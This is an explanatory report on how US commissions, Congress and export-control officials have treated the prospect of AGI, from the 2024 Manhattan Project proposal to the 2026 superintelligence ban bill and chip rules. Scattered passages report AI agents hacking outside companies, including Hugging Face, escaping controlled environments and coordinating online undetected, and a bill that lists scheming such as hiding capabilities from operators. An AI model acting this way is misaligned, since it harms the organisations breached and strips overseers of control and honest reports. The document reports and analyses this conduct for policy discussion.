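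Helberg also told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, an argument that doesn't depend on what China wants. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, defended the recommendation to Axios in February 2025, in a joint interview with Randall Schriver, then vice chair. Kuiken stressed the importance of being the first mover and talked about the Apollo programme and contracts with AI companies.

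The argument has some force, because if AGI would let its owner break into any computer network or do a decade of weapons research in a year, being second is dangerous even if the other side got there by accident. But going first is worth less if the lead is short. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, which had more secrecy than any AI company could hope for, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The American lead over Chinese AI laboratories may already be less than two years, and model weights are easy to steal. An AGI programme would need either much better security than AI companies have had or a reason to think that a lead of months would be decisive. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly have such a reason, but the commissioners who spoke to Reuters and Axios didn't base their argument on that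 expectation.

Helberg's example of what the government might do was fairly modest. He said energy is a significant bottleneck for training large models, so a public-private partnership could make it easier to get permits for data centres. The data-centre industry would have welcomed this whether or not AGI was coming, and Trump ordered faster permits in July 2025 without mentioning AGI. The week before the commission's report, OpenAI published its own blueprint for American AI strategy, which also asked for more government funding for AI. Helberg's employer, Palantir, sells AI software to the Pentagon. Helberg may have been sincere, but Palantir and several other companies stood to gain from the programme even if AGI never arrived.

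### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

The commissioners' proposed DX rating, which would give top priority to orders for AI chips and electrical transformers, closely follows the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, began in September 1942 by obtaining the right to use the highest wartime priority rating for its orders, because other programmes were taking the materials he needed. The proposed contracts also have a precedent, since private companies built and ran most of the project's plants. DuPont took a profit of one dollar for its work on plutonium.

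But the government was the only lawful buyer of what DuPont produced for the Manhattan Project, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers and investors who expect large profits. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. RAND puts the planned investment in Stargate, a single data-centre project led by OpenAI, at between $100 billion and $500 billion. Nobody would have built a uranium enrichment plant in 1942 without the government, but by 2024 private investors were already funding the AI race on a scale that Congress would have found hard to match. Federal money would therefore have added less than the name "Manhattan Project" implies. Federal powers over permits, power lines and priority orders might have helped more than money.

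The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as a secret crash project, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with how AI companies work. They sell access to their models soon after finishing them, publish some of their research and lose staff to one another. A secret programme would have to take some of the best researchers and chips out of that market. The Pentagon could do this, but it might slow the companies on which the American lead depended. The commissioners proposed contracts with the leading firms, which suggests they wanted to speed those firms up.

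If Congress funded AI companies to race, it would also be relying on people who have begun to doubt that racing is a good idea. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts that in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies, the heads of several leading AI firms endorsed a call to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed an open letter to the same effect.

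The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on timing. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. By July 1941, a British committee had worked out roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and estimated that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test took place in July 1945, so the estimate was about a year and a half too early, which is reasonably close for a device nobody had built before. The committee could make this estimate because it knew what the finished bomb had to do and could calculate most of the work required, which was largely separating uranium.

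Nobody can do this for AGI. Researchers disagree about whether the present approach will get there at all, and nobody can derive the computing power it would take from a known law. It is also unclear what would count as finishing. It is obvious whether a bomb has exploded, but the people running a programme to build a system better than the sharpest minds "at every task" could argue with auditors for years about which tasks to include. A government that started a Manhattan Project for AGI would be betting on a date, and perhaps the commissioners left the date out because they had no calculation to base one on.

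Apollo, which Kuiken mentioned, is a better comparison in some ways, because NASA worked largely in public and relied on private contractors throughout. But the commissioners set no deadline for AGI, while Kennedy gave Apollo a goal that everyone could recognise and a deadline of the end of the 1960s.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning about races. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, American intelligence officers found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued. People can sincerely believe they are in a race even when their evidence about the rival is thin, and better evidence may not stop them.

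### The reports of 2025 and 2026

Congress has not created the programme, although it has since dealt with AGI in bills and in defence law. The commission moved on to other subjects. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to combine several offices that handle export controls and sanctions into one "economic statecraft entity". The list follows the order of the report's chapters, so first place means less than it did in 2024. The technology initiative that drew attention was for quantum computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners argued that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy and make breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine. They wanted the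 United States to be first in quantum by 2030.

So the commissioners were willing to attach a year to a technology, and they do the same for other things. Their 2026 report discusses the Chinese military's progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. The AGI recommendation therefore didn't lack a date simply because the commission avoids giving them.

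The 2026 report appeared on 18 November. Its chapter on AI, listed on the page for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), has the title "Silicon to Sovereignty" and covers China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to model weights. (The commissioners could still write "AI" in the subtitle, because Trump's ban on the term applies to the executive branch and the commission belongs to the legislative branch.) Radio Free Asia, in a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, describes several on AI and none for an AGI programme:

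- independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models that Americans want to use in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data;
- more disclosure of where a model comes from;
- a change to export law under which a company selling advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sale didn't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.

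Like the DX rating, the last of these would give American buyers first claim on scarce chips. But the commissioners now proposed to do this by restricting sales to China, which makes sense if chips are valuable in 2027, regardless of what kind of AI arrives in 2035.

The change of subject is weak evidence that the commissioners had stopped expecting AGI, though they may have. The commission picks new topics every year, and members can still believe in a recommendation without repeating it. Schriver and Kuiken, who had advocated the project, were still on the commission, and by November 2026 they were its chair and vice chair. A better explanation may be that Congress had shown little interest in a Manhattan Project and that Chinese open models had become a more immediate problem. Still, if Schriver and Kuiken had come to think that AGI was two or three years away, one would expect them to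 have said so publicly and often.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a federal Manhattan Project for AI was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, a few days after the commission published that year's report. He compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He assigned it to the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew out of the original project. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train AI models that help researchers form hypotheses and run experiments.

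The commissioners wanted the United States to acquire AGI, whereas Trump wanted the mission to use AI to make discoveries in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The mission would be useful even if AI stayed roughly as good as it was in 2025, because scientists had barely begun to use the AI that already existed.

The Energy Department set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. That would be a very good result for science, but a strangely modest one if AGI arrived in 2029. Laboratories could then run as many artificial researchers as their computers allowed, and the department would have six or seven years left to do much better than double. Officials often choose targets they are confident of meeting, so the goal doesn't show that the department expected no AGI before 2035. But it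 is easier to explain if the people who set it were thinking of AI as a better scientific instrument.

The funding is also small compared with the Manhattan Project's. A November 2026 opinion column in Townhall put the contribution of several leading AI developers at $2.4 billion in computing power. That is slightly more than the Manhattan Project cost in 1940s dollars, but less than a tenth of its cost in today's dollars. The companies are donating the computing power, so Congress didn't have to appropriate money for it. The columnist wanted the President to direct the mission toward curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029, and called this "very doable". It would probably require AI much more capable than a 7 percent improvement suggests, and the Energy Department hasn't promised anything like it.

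## Laws, bills and hearings in Congress

Four senators urged their colleagues to find out how likely AGI was. Six months later, the U.S.-China commission asked for an AGI programme, which Congress did not fund. In December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon much of the job of assessing that likelihood. By the autumn of 2026, a few members wanted to make building superintelligence a crime.

### What Congress wrote in 2024

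On 15 May 2024, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the senators had first held off-the-record briefings and nine forums. More than 150 experts attended the forums, including the heads of OpenAI and Google. Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is skeptical of much of the excitement about AI, also attended.

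The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group saw a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose AI would become AGI. They added that there was no wide agreement on what AGI is or what would officially count as reaching it. They asked Senate committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base policy on the results. The senators gave no date or probability, and their statement is as consistent with a 5 percent chance of AGI by 2030 as with a 50 percent chance.

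The passage was also a small part of the roadmap, one item in a list on national security. But the senators noted that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI, and wanted this "long-term monitoring" to continue.

Two other requests are compatible with a late timeline, although they look more like signs of an early one. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research as soon as possible, with emergency funding to reach that level. They took the figure from the final report of NSCAI, which had expected AGI to be decades away. They also asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, perhaps as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons secrets. The chatbots of 2024 didn't need such a rule, so the senators evidently thought that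 much more dangerous systems were possible. But drawing up the rule early is a precaution that would be useful whether those systems came in 2027 or 2040.

The House had its own bipartisan task force, led by two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its final report came out in December 2024, with chapters on subjects such as data privacy, health care, farming and small business, but none on AGI. The chapters roughly follow how Congress divides its work among committees, and no committee is responsible for AGI, so the omission is only weak evidence that the task force thought AGI was far off.

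### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Title XV of the act includes a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

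The committee's members are very senior. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force sit on it, along with the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and the budget. Under the text of the law, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, they have to

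- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- analyse the "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could lead to AGI, from today's frontier models to chips modelled on the brain;
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and prepare defences against it;
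- plan how people will keep the ability to override such systems, and what money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon will need.

The second duty comes close to requiring a forecast of AGI. But the officers could meet it without naming a year, for example by describing what models might do if computing power kept growing at its present rate. They could also put any dates in a classified annex. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress the report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

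The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it should meet at least three times before the report is due. Congress did not require it to announce the meetings or publish minutes, so outsiders may learn little about its thinking before then.

In section 1535, Congress defined "artificial intelligence" by pointing to the five-part definition of 2019, but chose not to define AGI. In July 2025 Rounds, who helped write the Senate roadmap, had introduced *S. 2604* (2025), which defined AGI and proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April deadline. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee had its vaguer name by the time House and Senate negotiators released their compromise that December. Perhaps members who found AGI far-fetched could more easily accept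 a committee on "futures". Congress has therefore ordered a study of AGI without defining it, although the roadmap had made defining it the first task.

Majorities in both chambers voted for section 1535, so it is better evidence of what Congress would accept than the roadmap, which set out the views of four senators. But they voted for it as part of a law that authorised about $900 billion in spending, and a member who supported that law for its pay rise for soldiers may never have read section 1535. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, call the annual defence act one of the few "must-pass" bills, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in this one, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Lawfare also pointed out that many of the provisions are about current AI. In one, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it already uses.

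The committee also costs almost nothing compared with the rest of the defence budget, because its members already work in the same building and meet only quarterly. A legislator who gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within ten years would have had good reason to approve it. Ordering a study is a precaution, and it does not show that Congress expects AGI soon.

The law shows how respectable the subject had become. In 2016 the White House thought long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Nine years later, Congress could include an instruction for the country's most senior officers to plan for AGI in a must-pass bill, with little risk to the bill's passage.

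Section 1535 expires on 31 December 2027, which would end the planning committee. The date is only weak evidence that Congress doesn't confidently expect AGI in 2028, because legislators often put end dates on new committees to stop them from lasting forever, and they can extend this one in any annual defence act.

### What members have said and heard

Some members of Congress speak about AGI with more urgency than is reflected in current law. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who appeared as a witness, told them he expected truly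 transformative technology by the end of 2026.

Members often get their timelines from the witnesses they choose. A member who repeats one may believe it, or may just find it useful for arguing against China or the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a closed briefing in September 2026. He had been warning publicly about superintelligence for years, so the invitation suggests that some members took the possibility seriously, though it doesn't show how many agreed with him.

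By then, recent accidents were getting more of members' attention than forecasts were. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Members could support such bills without expecting AGI.

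### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced the most drastic proposal, an outright ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

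Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and create a cabinet department to enforce both.

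Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is roughly AGI, which OpenAI had released that day if Brockman was right. In the summary of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI must exceed human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

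Even the second definition sets a lower bar than the usual technical standard. A system slightly better than people at 60 percent of cognitive tasks would arguably break the law but not meet Ben Buchanan's test of "almost any cognitive task". The sponsors could therefore expect their "superintelligence" years before a technical researcher would.

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of the bill's "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.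 Biden's staff had listed this as something to test for.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The secretary of the new department would adjust the figure every year. A widely used AI chip of 2023 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second under realistic conditions, so reaching the threshold takes

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds on one chip, or about 290,000 days

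With 10,000 of these chips, it takes about a month. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the industry has already crossed the threshold. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold, or release new ones. They could presumably keep selling models they had already released, if they left them unchanged.

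The pause would end only once the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, which could take years. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

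Sanders and Casar have not said when they expect superintelligence. The permanent ban alone is weak evidence of their timelines, because prohibiting something that may never exist costs almost nothing. The pause is stronger evidence, since it would immediately stop the industry's main work, at a cost of many billions of dollars. Someone who thought superintelligence was 30 years away would have little reason to stop the training of new models in 2026 to prevent it.

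But they had other reasons to stop it. Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September announcement, described AI systems that had already escaped their makers' control and hacked other companies. It pointed out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had got onto the internet and were coordinating with one another, and it mentioned AI's use in creating new viruses. These complaints are about the models of 2026, and Sanders also distrusts the "Big Tech oligarchs" who own them, so he might have wanted a pause even if he expected no further progress.

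Casar extrapolated a little, saying that in four years AI had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to models too powerful to control properly. The sponsors also claimed that AI can already automate research to build smarter AI. These statements and the precursor rules suggest that the sponsors think superintelligence could come within years, though they may give it only a modest probability and regard the stakes as enormous.

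The bill's critics mostly did not address when superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake because it would deprive the country of medical breakthroughs and higher productivity (ITIF, 2026). He did not argue that superintelligence was too distant to be worth banning. His objection to the pause's effect on ordinary AI is stronger, and it holds regardless of when superintelligence arrives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

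Neither version of the bill has left committee. The House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that had failed to agree even on much milder rules.

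### Bills for less dramatic futures

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a milder response to the same danger a year earlier. They introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Like Sanders and Casar's bill, it defined artificial superintelligence. According to a summary by CongressDocket, the definition covered AI with abilities such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to test for danger before deciding what to forbid. Their bill would have the Energy Department start an evaluation programme within 90 days for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the later bill.

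The bill lists "scheming behavior", such as an AI hiding its true capabilities from its operators, among the incidents the programme should deal with. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This timetable suits people who expect the question to become pressing within a decade but see it as less urgent than Sanders does.

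A bill's "findings", the facts its sponsors give as reasons for a law, are one of the few places where a forecast can appear in a legislative text. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which reached the U.S. Congress in March 2026, includes several forecasts from industry leaders. One is Bill Gates's prediction that over the next decade humans "won't be needed for most things", such as making products, delivering packages or growing food. This would certainly be transformative AI, arriving by roughly the mid-2030s. The sponsors quote the prediction as a reason to stop building data centres. They might believe it, or they might only be using an industry leader's exaggerated claim to argue against his own industry.

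Many other bills do not depend on AI getting much better. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI legislation, lists measures on robocalls, deepfakes and the right to one's own likeness. The measures below range from one that would have made sense in 2023 to one that would halt all frontier AI development.

| Measure | Main sponsors | AI it deals with | Effect | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
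| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Buchanan (R), Sheehy (R) | Tools that imitate a person | Prohibits digital impersonation | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | AI agents in use today | Voluntary guidelines for organisations that use agents | Introduced September 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frontier models, among others | National rules, starting with frontier AI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
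| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing | In committee |
| Section 1535 | Rounds (R), for the original bill | Systems up to AGI | Study and planning | Law since December 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Systems from 10²⁵ operations up to superintelligence | Pause and ban | In committee |

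Sponsors introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders announced his ban. Common Dreams reports that the bill would only direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

Obernolte's draft is the more interesting sign of change because he had led the task force whose 2024 report had no chapter on AGI. Eighteen months later, he and Lori Trahan put the governance of frontier AI in the first title of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). He had evidently come to think that the best models needed their own rules, though he may not have changed his mind about AGI.

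Some legislators worried more about regulation than about AI. An earlier House bill, described in CongressDocket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), would have temporarily stopped states from enforcing certain AI laws while the federal government developed a national plan. People who expected superintelligence within two years might still have supported the bill if they thought state laws would slow America down and let China get there first. So neither support for AI rules nor opposition to them is a reliable sign of how soon someone expects transformative AI.

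### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November 2026, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, and Miller (2026), in *Balance of power latest*. Mesa reported that they flipped seven Republican seats to reach at least 54 in the Senate and, on an Associated Press estimate, won about 255 of the 435 House seats.

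The election result changes who decides which bills get a hearing. Sanders and Casar had said their ban should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1". The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AGI, since the cost of living, the war with Iran and the general direction of the country shaped the election, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

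Their colleagues may not agree. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a different Democratic programme, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), in July. Its four parts cover building data centres responsibly, competition and consumer trust, preparing workers, and national security. The first begins with how data centres affect electricity and water in nearby towns. Mesa describes an incoming party that includes both democratic socialists and moderates who won Senate seats in states Trump had carried, and each group will claim credit for the victory.

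Both versions of the ban will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passed, Trump would almost certainly veto it. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, normally 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, the sponsors would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. A Democrat could therefore vote for it in 2027 to please supporters, knowing it would not become law, so the vote would be weaker evidence of what that member expects from AI. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due four weeks after the new Congress begins.

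## Chip export controls and what they imply about timing

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell their best AI chips to China, and until 2026 BIS refused these licences by default. The controls have cost chipmakers billions of dollars in sales and given Chinese firms a strong reason to make their own chips. Neither the government's willingness to accept these effects nor President Trump's later decision to allow some sales is enough to show whether officials expected AGI soon.

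### How the controls work

Compute is the ingredient of AI that the United States can most easily withhold. A company can copy an algorithm or a data set in minutes, and researchers publish many of their methods, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips sold outside China, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. All four companies depend on American technology. Under its foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence even for a chip made in Taiwan if American software or equipment helped to produce it.

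BIS ranks chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since late 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China, as have some weaker ones. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, also matters, especially for running a model after training.

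| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Exporters can sell chips that require a licence if BIS approves the application. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it usually refuses, and under "case-by-case" review officials weigh each sale. Officials can open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

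BIS also restricts the equipment that China would need to make its own chips. In December 2024 it revised its definition of an advanced chip (summarised in Holland & Knight, 2024). A processor qualifies if its transistors are not flat or if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. Flash memory qualifies if it has at least 128 layers, and working memory qualifies if, for example, each cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres. The same rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data.

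Export controls on chips affect Chinese companies within months, but controls on chipmaking equipment mostly affect the chips those companies could have made several years later, because a chip factory takes years to build and longer to run well. Officials who were certain that AGI would arrive within 18 months would have had little use for the equipment controls of December 2024. US officials were evidently planning for a contest that would last at least into the later 2020s, though they may also have thought it could end sooner.

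### What Biden's officials said they wanted

The best-known statement of the policy's aim came three weeks before the October 2022 rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan told a technology conference that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", which required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough, and he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the technologies that underpin many others, including the chips that process and store data.

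Sullivan did not mention AGI in the speech. The only period he named was "the coming decade", which runs to 2032, and he gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance over that decade as computing. His example of what export controls could do was Russia, which he said had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, so he seems to have been thinking about conventional wars.

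But the change of aim probably means that Sullivan expected large returns from more computing power. A two-generation lead is enough if each new chip only does familiar jobs somewhat faster, and less reassuring if a country with ten times the compute can build a different kind of AI. Around the same time, he had his staff rehearse an AI arms race with China in which AGI was one possible outcome. Near-term AGI requires large returns from compute, but Sullivan could have expected those returns without expecting AGI soon.

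The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 export controls in military terms, writing that they restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Allen and Goldston of CSIS thought frontier AI was the real reason for the controls, but they did not claim that officials expected AGI by any date. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls, is the former official who comes closest to linking them with near-term AGI, but he defended them as a good idea however the technology turned out. If he was right, a well-informed sceptic of near-term AGI in his job would have supported them too, so the controls are almost no evidence of when anyone expected AGI.

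### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered the whole world. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries, and kept chips from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The capped countries included close US partners such as Israel and Poland.

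The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that some governments could double their caps, to as many as 100,000 of the advanced chips of the day. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, that many chips could do all the computing that went into GPT-4 in about six days:

2 × 10²⁵ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁵ seconds

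The cap would therefore have limited a country's share of the far larger computing clusters that companies were planning for the later 2020s, but it would not have stopped the country from training a model as good as the best of 2023. A cap at that level makes sense to people who expect scale to keep mattering and the resulting models to be worth controlling. The White House also wanted to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models from "non-trusted actors", which fits the same belief.

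The official reasons are more cautious. In the rule's opening pages, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote that improvements in performance "may continue" as developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models. It warned that more capable models would bring dangers including military and intelligence uses, easier access to weapons of mass destruction for untrained people, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. None of these requires AGI. BIS also gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for three of its provisions. This schedule makes more sense if the decisive year is 2030 than if it is 2026.

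Even so, the decision to impose the caps is probably the best evidence in the export rules that Biden's officials expected very powerful AI fairly soon. They could have waited to see whether the caps were necessary, and someone who expected AI to matter greatly only in the 2040s would have had no reason to quarrel with Poland about data centres in 2025. The evidence is weaker because the administration had only seven days left in office and could leave the next one to deal with the complaints.

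### The withdrawal and the H20

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American allies had protested against it. A Trump official who expected AGI in 2028 could have welcomed the withdrawal, reasoning that American companies would reach AGI first if they could sell chips freely to friendly countries.

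The administration remained wary of China that month. According to the law firm Freshfields, BIS determined in guidance that access to advanced chips for training AI models in China could enable military intelligence work and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It also warned companies that using advanced chips from Chinese firms would be presumed to break American export rules. Trump's BIS kept the main reason for the old controls but dropped the limits on everyone else.

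The government was less consistent about the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip to fall below the 2023 export limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) about a seventh of the H200's, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. The government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. Three months later, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

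Officials are unlikely to have changed their minds about AGI twice between April and July. GPT-5's reception led some of them to dismiss the idea of imminent AGI, but the model came out in August, after the reversal. Motives other than beliefs about AGI must therefore explain at least one of the two decisions, and perhaps both.

### The case for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BIS, gave his reasons on CNBC that July. He said the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, in large enough numbers that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks argued that refusing to sell would hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to design better chips and then compete with Nvidia around the world.

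Neither argument includes a date for AGI. Both are about how quickly Chinese companies would replace American chips if they had to. Sacks did reject the idea of a rapid take-off that August, and someone with that belief has less to fear from selling chips. But someone who thought a rapid take-off quite possible could also have accepted his argument about Huawei.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS moved applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if they met several conditions:

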